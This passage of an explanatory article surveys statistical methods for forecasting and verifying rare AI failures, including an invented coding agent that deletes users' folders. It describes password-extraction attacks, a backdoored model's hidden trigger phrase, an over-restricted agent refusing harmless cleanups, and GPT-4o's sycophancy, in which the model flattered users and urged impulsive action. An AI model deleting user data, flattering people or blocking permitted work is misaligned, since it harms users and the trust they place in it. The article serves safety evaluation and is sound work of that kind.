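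Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they made the same forecasts by fitting a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors, converted from a logarithmic scale to multiples.

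| Forecast | Error with the line | Error with the normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a given elicitation probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad response | 19-fold | 330-fold |

An average error of 47-fold is large, but the forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which is often tiny. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The average error was about 1.5-fold, but the largest deployment had only 10,000 queries.

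The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the test contains. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the queries differ, and they never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Extrapolating from a test set of 1,000 to a coding agent's 2 million sessions would require a factor of 2,000.

### When the test lacks the dangerous case

For the invented agent, the bigger problem is that a random test of 1,000 sessions has only a 1% chance of including any triggered sessions. The ten highest scores would almost certainly come from sessions in which a deletion is nearly impossible. A line fitted to those scores can't predict that triggered sessions fail 15% of the time.

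Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, work out how much each source of error contributes. They split the difference between the forecast and the actual highest score into four parts:

forecast − actual = T + C − G + remainder

*T* comes from fitting a line to only a few top scores. It is usually positive, so on its own it makes the forecast too pessimistic, which is the safer mistake. *C* can have either sign and appears when the scores follow a curve rather than a line. *G* appears when a rare, dangerous kind of input is missing from the test but present in use, and it always lowers the forecast. The remainder shrinks as the test grows, if the distribution is smooth enough.

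In one experiment, a small language model had a secret password and instructions not to reveal it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts therefore contained no such attack about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts contained about three on average. The experiment was designed to make the forecast fail, but the problem also appeared with real prompts. On toxic messages from WildChat, the forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models evaluated.

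They propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, forecast the deployment's highest scores from the test, and train the model to reduce the squared error. This cut the error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training against leaks, correcting the forecasts afterwards, or doing both cut it by a factor of less than six. In a second experiment, where a program had to find its way through a grid with traps, the method cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training did.

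Training can also make a model more predictable by making it worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks training signals that would raise a risk score. With this method, the highest leak probability fell greatly, as it did with ordinary training against leaks.

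This method would not have helped the coding company much before its first deletion. Its training needs large sets of examples that include the rare kind of input, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on the kinds they had trained on. A company that already has examples of the linked-folder problem would probably rather fix it than make it predictable. The method seems more useful for password leaks and similar risks, where developers know the general form of an attack but not the exact prompts.

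### Measuring very small probabilities

Jones and colleagues mostly relied on exact sentences because sampling whole responses takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the compute needed. They first show why a single response per query is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

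To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sample from the copy, which misbehaves far more often, and then correct for the difference. The method is called importance sampling, and its estimate from *k* responses is

(1/k) × Σ [P(response under the original) ÷ P(response under the copy)] × h

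where *h* is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose 100 of 500 responses from the copy are harmful, and the original is on average 0.0005 times as likely to write them. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred ordinary samples from the original would contain no harmful response at all about 95% of the time.

If the copy differs too much from the original, it will produce harmful responses that the original would almost never write and miss the ones the original would write. Angell and colleagues therefore adjust how strongly they shift the copy, and may let the original take over after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also report some probabilities far below one in a million, which 10,000 samples are too few to check.

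Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 309 requests 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the most dangerous of its 25 rewrites. An engineer who precisely measures the risk for one wording can therefore still misjudge the risk in use by a factor of about 200,000.

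They then used the resulting 7,725 queries to test a forecast. They measured the harm probabilities of a random 30% and predicted how likely it was that the worst of *n* queries from the other 70% would exceed a threshold:

1 − (share of queries at or below the threshold)ⁿ

If 1% of the measured queries exceed the threshold, for example, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The predictions matched the results closely, but the test was easy, partly because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. If Angell and colleagues split the rewrites individually, as their description suggests, nearly all 309 original requests also had rewrites in both groups. The test would then show that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but not whether it can predict the effect of new kinds of request.

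The method also requires access to the model's weights, and it was tried only on single responses from models that don't reason before answering. An agent's session may contain thousands of tokens, so the ratio of probabilities would vary enormously between sessions. For a deletion that happens in 15% of replays, ordinary replay is simpler.

Other researchers estimate how often a rare input will make a model produce a given token. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that importance sampling is likely to fail if the search can't find any input that causes the behaviour. It proposes instead fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and estimating the probability from that. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared such methods on very small models, for probabilities from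 one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Some methods often returned zero, while another tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the best choice depends on which error would do more harm. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

### Amplification finds failures but does not count them

All these methods require someone to know which failure to look for. The Goodfire technique used earlier to look for a cause in training amplifies the difference between two versions of a model. It can reveal failures that nobody has thought of, sometimes in a few dozen samples.

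Amplification increases a behaviour's rate by an amount that depends on the model, the prompt and the chosen strength, so engineers can't divide the amplified rate by a standard factor to recover the true one. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, amplification raised the share of harmful answers given by one of the medical-advice models described earlier from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30, more than 300-fold. For a model that was supposed to produce a hidden phrase only after a trigger, the rate rose 100-fold, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. A third model, only 5% of the way through a training stage, refused a harmful request in all 50,000 ordinary samples but complied in 1 of 25 amplified ones. Goodfire says the technique is for detecting behaviours and would overestimate their frequency.

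In principle, engineers could use the amplified model as the unsafe copy in Angell and colleagues' method, since both versions' probabilities are known and the correction would remove the exaggeration. But this would give the rate for only one prompt, so they would also need to know how often users send prompts like it.

Amplification can miss failures too. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, point out that if the relevant tokens are still very improbable after training, amplifying strongly enough to bring them out may make the model write nonsense. They instead run both versions on ordinary text, without generating anything, and list the tokens whose scores rose most. On a model that other researchers had trained to have many hidden biases, the list contained tokens related to about a third of them. For the coding agent, either technique might show that the new version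 is more likely to delete folders. But both detect only differences between versions, so they could easily miss the linked-folder flaw, which the old version had too.

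## Checking whether a fix worked

The invented company's engineers now know that linked folders trigger the deletions, so they can change the model, its instructions or its tools. If no user loses files in the weeks after the change, the fix may have worked, or the company may have been lucky. If the fix did nothing and deletions continued at 1.5 per million sessions, there would still be a 47% chance of seeing none in 500,000 sessions.

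### Reliability growth

Engineers developing a new machine often repair the prototype after each failure and run it again. In *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, Duane (1964) found that several very different machines had improved at remarkably similar rates during development. When he plotted average running time per failure against total running time on logarithmic axes, the points fell roughly on a straight line.

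A straight line on that plot means that the cumulative number of failures, *N*, follows a power law:

N(t) = λtᵝ

Here *t* is the running time, or the number of sessions for the coding agent, and λ sets the scale. If β is 1, failures arrive at a constant rate. If β is below 1, they become rarer, which engineers call reliability growth, and if it is above 1, they become more frequent. With a β of 0.5, a machine has to run four times as long to double its total failures. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, gives typical industrial results that correspond to a β between 0.4 and 0.7.

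Larry Crow later turned Duane's line into a statistical model at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, hence the name Crow-AMSAA. It treats failures as a Poisson process whose rate at time *t* is the slope of N(t), or λβtᵝ⁻¹. Suppose *n* failures occur at times t₁ to tₙ in a test that ends at time *T*. Their likelihood is the product of the rates at those times, multiplied by e to the power −λTᵝ. Its logarithm is

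ln L = n ln λ + n ln β + (β − 1) Σ ln tᵢ − λTᵝ

The best estimates are the values that make this as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = n ÷ Tᵝ. Doing the same for β and substituting that value of λ gives

β = n ÷ Σ ln(T ÷ tᵢ)

Suppose the company adjusted the agent's instructions after each of the new version's three deletions, which came after 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4 million sessions out of 2 million. Then

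β = 3 ÷ (ln 10 + ln 4 + ln 1.43) = 3 ÷ 4.05 = 0.74

The deletion rate appears to have improved. The fitted rate drops to 1.1 per million sessions by the end of the period, and the model forecasts two deletions in the next 2 million sessions instead of three.

Three deletions are far too few to establish a trend. If the power law holds, β multiplied by the sum of logarithms (here 4.05) varies like the total of three random waiting times that average 1 each, which is between 0.62 and 7.22 in 95% of cases. The 95% interval for β therefore runs from about 0.15 to 1.79, so the agent could be improving quickly or getting worse. The company should expect 0.3 deletions in the next 2 million sessions at the lower limit and about seven at the upper limit. Even with a constant rate (β = 1), three deletions would look at least this much like improvement 23% of the time. If the estimate of β stayed at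 0.74, the company would need about 37 deletions before the interval excluded a constant rate.

### How long to wait after a fix

A simpler check is to count the sessions since the fix. By the rule of three, if the old rate was 1.5 failures per million sessions, the company needs about 2 million sessions without a failure to reject "no change" at the 95% level.

That figure treats the rate of 1.5 as known, though it comes from only three deletions. The conditional test used earlier to compare the two versions accounts for this uncertainty and requires about 3.4 million failure-free sessions. Rejecting "no change" is also only weak evidence that the flaw is gone, because a fix that only halved the rate would still have a 22% chance of producing no deletions in 2 million sessions.

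The engineers can learn more by counting only sessions that contain the trigger. The new version's first 2 million sessions included 20 of these, and each had a 15% chance of ending in a deletion. If the fix didn't work, there would be only a 4% chance of another 20 passing without a deletion. But if users have heard about the problem and stopped using linked folders, the next 2 million sessions may contain only five with the trigger. An unrepaired agent would get through all five without a deletion 44% of the time, so 2 million sessions without a deletion would be very weak evidence that the fix worked.

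Replays are much faster. Nineteen clean replays of a session that used to fail 15% of the time are enough to reject the hypothesis that the fix changed nothing, and the engineers can run them in an afternoon. They should run the replays first and use the waiting period to look for problems that the replays don't cover.

If a user loses files during the waiting period, the engineers will probably try another fix and restart the count from zero. This makes the test too lenient, because a company that keeps restarting the count will eventually pass by luck. If ten fixes in a row are useless, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will be followed by 2 million clean sessions.

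*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) calculates how much more testing software needs after a failure has been repaired. The example is software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. To give 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies, it must handle 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure. If it fails on the 1,000th and engineers repair it, it must then handle another 5,635 without a failure, because an early failure suggests that the software is poor in general. If it first fails on the 4,602nd, it must handle another 2,033 after the repair.

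This calculation is pessimistic because it treats the repaired software as no better than before. It also ignores the possibility that the repair made things worse. Suppose the coding company wants 95% confidence that its new version deletes data less often than the old version, which did so 0.5 times per million sessions. It needs 6 million sessions without a deletion if it trusts the fix enough to ignore the three earlier deletions, and 13.5 million if it assumes the fix did nothing.

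### Why testing cannot show extremely low rates

Some systems need failure rates so low that no realistic test could confirm them. Passenger aircraft, for example, must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) use failures of a military-style command and control system to show how quickly the returns from testing and repair diminish.

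| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first and last rows, the running time increased almost twelvefold, but the time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the faults that cause the most failures early, so the remaining faults take longer to find and removing each one helps less. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

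A test without failures doesn't solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, and then sees no failures for a time t₀, should give the system this chance of surviving a further time *t*:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 2 million sessions without a deletion, the coding agent would have a 50% chance of getting through the next 2 million without one, and a 17% chance of getting through the next 10 million. An aircraft system would need to run for a billion hours without a failure to have a 50% chance of running for another billion without one.

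Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

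They also asked whether a growth model could shorten the test by extrapolation. In an earlier experiment, programmers removed six bugs from a small program, and the probability of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first removal to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 removals. But the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely by then that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

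Butler and Finelli accept that engineers can test a system to this standard if it handles few inputs in real use and they can feed it test inputs much faster. Coding agents fit this description slightly better than flight controls, because a company can run thousands of simulated sessions at once. But to show that its agent deletes data less than once in a billion sessions, the company would need 3 billion sessions without a deletion, 1,500 times as many as the new version has had. The simulated sessions would also have to resemble real ones closely, including in whatever rare details cause the remaining deletions.

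One solution is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so reactors needed separate protection as well. The coding company could send every deleted file to a recycle bin that keeps it for 30 days. If the bin failed to preserve the files only once in 1,000 deletions, the rate of permanent losses would apparently fall from 1.5 per million sessions to 1.5 per billion.

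This assumes the two failures are independent, which is doubtful, since an agent clearing disk space may also empty the bin. The same problem applies when a second model checks the first one's commands. In experiments, separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because the same inputs were difficult for all of them.

### When the fix may be perfect

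Engineers often have evidence about a fix besides whether failures recur. For example, they may have found the faulty line of code and have good reason to think their change removed the fault completely. Conservative Bayesian inference combines such a belief with test results while assuming the worst about everything the engineers can't justify.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, ask for only one judgement in advance, the probability *P* that the software has no relevant fault. If it does have one, it fails with some unknown probability *q* each time it runs. After a number of past runs without failure, the chance that a number of future runs will also be free of failure is

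[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(past + future)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^past]

The method uses whichever value of *q* makes this chance lowest. This is an intermediate value, because a bad fault would almost certainly have appeared in the past runs, and a tiny one would do little harm in the future. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that no more complicated set of beliefs about *q* can give a lower result.

The table applies the formula to the coding agent after 2 million clean sessions.

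| Prior chance that the fix is perfect | Chance of no deletions in next 2 million sessions | In next 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at least 48% | at least 21% |
| 50% | at least 83% | at least 65% |
| 90% | at least 97% | at least 94% |

The prior belief strongly affects forecasts, especially those far into the future. Over a long enough period, the guaranteed chance of no failures always falls back to *P*, because a fault that exists will eventually cause a failure. More clean sessions raise the guaranteed chance for the near future. After 20 million of them, even a sceptic who starts with a prior of 10% can be at least 90% sure that the next 2 million will be clean.

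It is hard to justify a particular value of *P*. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many forecasts and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. Few software engineers get this kind of feedback. The company could use its own record of past fixes. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for someone who starts with no opinion, *n* successes in *n* attempts give the next attempt a (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) chance of success. Four perfect fixes in a row would justify a *P* of 83%, if the company could be sure that those fixes were perfect and that the new one is similar.

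Retraining can't make a deletion impossible, because a language model gives every possible command some probability, however small. A file tool that refuses to delete anything through a link could make it impossible, at least for this trigger. In practice the difference may be small, because a failure rate very close to zero gives almost the same forecast as zero.

The method is conservative only about the beliefs that engineers leave unspecified. It still assumes that sessions fail independently. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, warn that small departures from independence can significantly affect the results. Such departures are likely for a coding agent, because one user may run the same job every night.

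### When an update replaces the whole system

Growth models work best when each repair changes only a small part of a machine. Retraining a language model can change its behaviour everywhere, including on tasks unrelated to the fault. Even for ordinary machines, ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* says that the growth model it describes is meant for tracking reliability within one phase of testing, not across phases. Each retraining arguably starts a new phase. The version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates by May 2025, according to Willison (2025), so a single curve fitted to all its failures would have combined data from several different models.

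Discarding all evidence from before an update would be wasteful, though. Researchers who study self-driving cars have the same problem, because the software changes too often for each version to drive hundreds of millions of test miles. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much of the old evidence still counts if engineers are confident, but not certain, that a change did no harm.

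Their results depend on the form of that confidence. Suppose engineers believe only that 90% of systems built by the new method are at least as safe as those built by the old one. A long safe record for the old system can then reduce confidence in the new one, because it suggests that the old system was exceptionally good and that the new one may be ordinary. This doesn't happen if the engineers would be 90% sure that the change did no harm no matter how safe the old system turned out to be. Even then, the old record alone can guarantee at most 90% confidence that the new system meets its target, however many miles the old one drove.

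The stronger belief is reasonable if engineers add a separate check that can only block dangerous actions, because the new system fails only where the old one would have failed. The coding company could make this argument for a filter on delete commands, but not for a retrained model, which might avoid linked folders and start deleting something else.

Old evidence becomes weaker even when the software stays the same and only its use changes. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through a winter and is about to drive in summer, when conditions are easier. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their numerical example, 1,000 traffic situations handled without failure in winter provide as much evidence about summer safety as about 120 handled in summer.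 They leave software updates to future work.

A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that most growth models ignore this or average it out, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. They cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Testing only the repaired function can't detect new faults elsewhere, so the company should also rerun its other tests.

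It should then release the fix gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for self-driving cars in which operators start with a small deployment and expand it as evidence of safe driving accumulates. Suppose the coding company's fix accidentally raised the deletion rate tenfold, to 15 per million sessions. If the company gave the fix to a tenth of its users first, it would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion in their first 200,000 sessions, and about three users would lose files. In a full release, about 30 would lose files over the same period.

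### Testing a patch on withheld variants

Developers naturally test a patch on the cases that users reported. If they also trained the model on those cases, it may have learned to handle them, perhaps by recognising the folder names, without learning anything about linked folders in general. The three original sessions would then replay perfectly while other users kept losing files.

To test for this, someone outside the repair team should write new cases with the same trigger and keep them from the developers until the patch is finished. The 50 projects the engineers built earlier to test their explanation would work if nobody used them to design the patch. The test should also include harmless cleanups that the agent ought to complete, because a model that refuses to delete anything would pass every other test. The results below are invented.

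| Version | Deletes data in reported sessions | Deletes data in withheld projects | Completes harmless cleanups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 15% | 12% | 96% |
| Retrained on the reported sessions | 0% | 9% | 95% |
| Told never to delete folders | 0% | 1% | 31% |
| File tool refuses to delete through links | 0% | 0% | 94% |

All three patches appear to fix the problem in every reported session. The withheld projects show that retraining achieved little, and the harmless cleanups show that the blanket instruction made the agent nearly useless for this kind of work. Only the change to the file tool fixes the problem while keeping the agent acceptably useful.

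The number of different projects matters more than the number of runs in each. Suppose a patch fails in one out of ten kinds of project. Engineers who tested ten projects would miss this 35% of the time, however often they ran each one, but with 50 projects they would miss it only 0.5% of the time. Even if all 50 passed, up to 6% of similar projects could still be at risk. The variants also test only the trigger the engineers have identified. If Waymo had built variants only of buses that its software misread, for example, it would not have discovered that a remote assistant could give the car a wrong answer.

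Withheld variants lose their value if developers keep using them. Suppose a team tries ten patches, each of which still deletes data in 2% of runs. Each patch has a 13% chance of passing 100 runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 76%. If one does, the team will release it and believe that it works. After a failed attempt, the testers should write fresh variants, or keep a second set for the patch the company intends to release. They should tell the developers what kind of failure occurred without showing them the cases.

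### The GPT-4o rollback

An update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering passed OpenAI's tests even though the failure was common. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back on 28 April. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

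ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so small numbers were not the problem. The problem was that nobody had defined flattery as a failure to look for. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the automated evaluations didn't catch it, and the human testers were told to focus on tone and style, with no explicit mention of sycophancy. Some of them thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead with the release because of favourable A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's.

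People often like flattery, so the fault may have improved the A/B results. In that case, a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. With a suitable case definition, a small test would have been enough to detect the fault. If 5% of replies to ordinary requests were excessively flattering, a test of 59 replies would have had a 95% chance of including at least one.

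The rollback resembled a dechallenge in medicine, in which a doctor stops a drug to see whether a side effect goes away. If the same prompts produce less flattery after a company restores the earlier version, something that changed between the two versions must be the cause. Rerunning prompts is a better check than counting complaints, which may fall just because news coverage has ended. A rollback also protects users before anyone understands the cause. OpenAI began this one within three days.

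The rollback could not show which part of the update caused the sycophancy. OpenAI suspected a combination of several training changes, but restoring the old version reversed all of them together. To test this suspicion, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with each change left out in turn, and then with pairs left out. The rollback also could not show that the earlier version was free of sycophancy, or that the next update would be. OpenAI also announced changes to its training and system prompts, more guardrails, wider user testing before release and additional evaluations, but the rollback provided no evidence about whether any of these would work.

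The coding company could also roll back to the old version. In the replays, that version deleted the linked folder about half as often as the new one, so rolling back should roughly halve the number of users who lose their files, but it would not remove the flaw.

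## When harm per incident varies enormously

Rolling back should halve the number of deletions, but the harm it prevents depends on what the agent would have deleted. Expected harm is the expected number of incidents multiplied by the average harm per incident. With only a handful of incidents, we can estimate the expected number much more reliably than the average harm.

Suppose the new version's three deletions cost their users $1,300, $1,800 and $3,200, an average of $2,100. The 95% interval for the expected number of deletions per 2 million sessions runs from 0.6 to 8.8, but an interval for the average loss may have no upper limit. If one deletion in 1,000 wipes a production database worth $10 million, those rare cases add $10,000 to the average, and you couldn't detect them from three ordinary losses. Harm of this kind is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events account for most of the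 total.

### Power-law tails

Statisticians often describe heavy tails with a power law. In its simplest form, the Pareto distribution, no loss is below a minimum *m*, and the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

The exponent α controls how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, losses above $100,000 are a tenth as common as losses above $10,000, and if α is 2, they are a hundredth as common. The mean is αm ÷ (α − 1) when α is above 1 and infinite otherwise. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less.

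A distribution of losses can have an infinite mean even though every loss is finite. The average of the observed losses then never settles, because new extremes keep pushing it up. With a tail exponent of 0.74, for example, collecting ten times as many incidents would typically more than double the average.

Suppose the deletion losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000 and an exponent of 1.2. The mean is six times the minimum, or $6,000, and the median is 1.8 times the minimum, or about $1,800. Only 12% of losses exceed the mean, so the chance that none of three does is

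(1 − 6^−1.2)³ = 69%

The company's three losses are typical of this distribution, yet their average is only about a third of the true mean. For most measurements, halving the typical error in the average takes four times as many observations, but with an exponent of 1.2 it takes 64 times as many. In the long run, the worst 1% of deletions would cause 46% of the harm.

Some papers report the exponent as α, some report α + 1 (the exponent of the probability density), and others report the shape parameter ξ, which is 1 ÷ α. A reported exponent of 1.5 could therefore imply either a finite or an infinite mean.

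### The chance of a new record

The company can estimate the chance that the fourth deletion will be the worst so far without assuming any distribution for the losses. It only has to assume that no two losses are equal and that the incidents are exchangeable, meaning equally likely to happen in any order. The largest of the four losses is then equally likely to be the first, second, third or fourth, so the fourth has a 1 in 4 chance of exceeding the first three. *Extremes and Records* (2019) derives the general rule, 1 in *n* for the *n*th observation, for independent draws from any continuous distribution. By the same reasoning, there is a 50% chance that at least one of the next three deletions will set a record, and a 90% chance that at least one of the next 27 will.

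The size of the new record depends on the distribution. In the Pareto example, losses above any level average six times that level. A fourth deletion that beat the $3,200 record would cost $19,200 on average, though half of such deletions would cost less than $5,700. If the exponent were 1.1 instead of 1.2, the average new record would be 11 times the old one.

AI incidents are often not exchangeable. If users keep giving the agent access to more valuable systems, the chance that the fourth deletion is the worst will be higher than 1 in 4. The chance will be lower if the company started paying attention only because the third loss was so large.

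The largest recorded loss also tends to rise as incidents accumulate, even if the failures are no worse. With a tail exponent of 1.2, the largest of 1,000 losses is typically about seven times the largest of 100. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of cases, from a refund policy invented by Air Canada's chatbot in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025, as evidence that the worst harm per incident is growing. The paper is a plan for insuring AI agents, and its lead author works for an AI insurance company. But it also estimates that the number of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, which would have produced larger records even if the failures were no worse. Usage grew faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%, although the paper warns that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

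### Estimating a tail from its largest events

Extreme value theory, which Jones and colleagues used to forecast a model's worst response, can also estimate how large losses might become. In the peaks-over-threshold method, analysts choose a high threshold and study only the amounts by which losses exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

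P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is the scale parameter and ξ is the shape parameter. Analysts don't need to know how ordinary losses are distributed, but they do need to choose the threshold carefully. If it is too high, few losses are left to study, and if it is too low, the data include losses that don't follow the formula.

The Hill estimator is a simpler way to estimate ξ. For *k* losses above a threshold *u*, it is

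ξ = [ln(x₁ ÷ u) + … + ln(xₖ ÷ u)] ÷ k

With a threshold of $1,000, the company's three losses give a ξ of 0.67, or an α of 1.5. The sum of the logarithms varies in the same way as the one in the reliability growth calculation, so the 95% interval for α runs from 0.3 to 3.6. The average loss could therefore be anywhere from $1,400 to infinity. If the estimate of α were 1.2, the company would need about 130 losses to rule out an infinite mean, even if it knew that the losses followed a Pareto distribution.

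The table shows how much depends on the exponent. It assumes that three deletions are expected in the next 2 million sessions.

| Exponent α | Average loss | Chance of at least one loss above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Infinite | 7% |
| 1.2 | $6,000 | 1.2% |
| 2 | $2,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 | $1,500 | 0.0003% |

The company's three losses hardly distinguish between these exponents. They are 2.4 times as probable with an exponent of 1.2 as with an exponent of 3, and the other likelihood ratios are smaller. But the chance of a loss above $100,000 varies by a factor of 24,000 across the same exponents.

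Real samples are harder than this one, because nobody knows where the power law begins or whether there is one. *Measuring heavy-tailedness of distributions* (2017) concludes that a good estimate of the exponent seems unrealistic for samples of up to 30 from a distribution that approaches its power law slowly. *Adjusted Empirical Likelihood Method for the Tail Index of A Heavy-Tailed Distribution* (2019) found in simulations that a conventional confidence interval for the Hill estimate very often missed the true value when it used few observations. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) warns that fitting a straight line to the points on a logarithmic plot can give substantially wrong results and doesn't test whether the data follow a power law at all. Its own tests ruled out a power law in some data sets where others had proposed one.

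### Wars and pandemics

There are far more recorded wars than recorded serious AI incidents, but the average harm of a war is still disputed. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 casualties each. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 331 with more than 25,000 casualties. The shape parameter was about 1.5, which corresponds to a tail exponent α of 0.67 and an infinite mean. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) found similar tails in two other war databases, equivalent to α values of 0.54 and 0.63.

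The true mean can't be infinite, because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the scale so that the upper limit moves to infinity. If *L* is the lowest death toll considered and *H* is the world population, each toll *Y* becomes

Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y) ÷ (H − L)]

*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) estimates average harm when harm has an upper limit, as a death toll can't exceed the population. Taleb and Cirillo first apply a smooth transformation that stretches tolls more the closer they are to the limit. With a population of 7.2 billion, a toll of 73 million hardly changes, but a toll of 3.6 billion becomes 5 billion. They then fit the tail to the stretched data and convert back to get a finite average, which they call the shadow mean. They explain that the smooth transformation lets them use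 extreme value theory, whereas cutting the distribution off at the limit would not.

After scaling each war to the population of 2015, they estimated a shadow mean of 36.9 million casualties for wars with more than 145,000 casualties, compared with an average of 17.7 million in the data. The result is not very sensitive to the limit, since raising it to 9 billion people increased the shadow mean only to 40.4 million. A tenfold error in the limit would change the shadow mean about 2.4-fold, which matters more for AI harms, where the limit is often unknown.

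Cirillo and Taleb also argue that the decades without an enormous war are no evidence that war has declined. In their unscaled data, wars with at least 5 million casualties began 93 years apart on average. If such wars happen at random at that rate, there is a 52% chance of 60 years without one. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, a reply to critics, Taleb calls the apparent drop in violence after 1945 an optical illusion that naturally follows a very large event.

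Critics mainly object to using the past to predict the future. Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* accepts that a war with 10 million deaths is a real possibility if future wars are drawn from the same distribution as past ones. In a talk on the paper, Spagat objects that this leaves open whether the world has become more peaceful. Neither a quiet period nor a model that assumes a constant risk can prove whether the risk has fallen. Past incidents are an even less reliable guide for AI agents, because their developers replace the models every few months.

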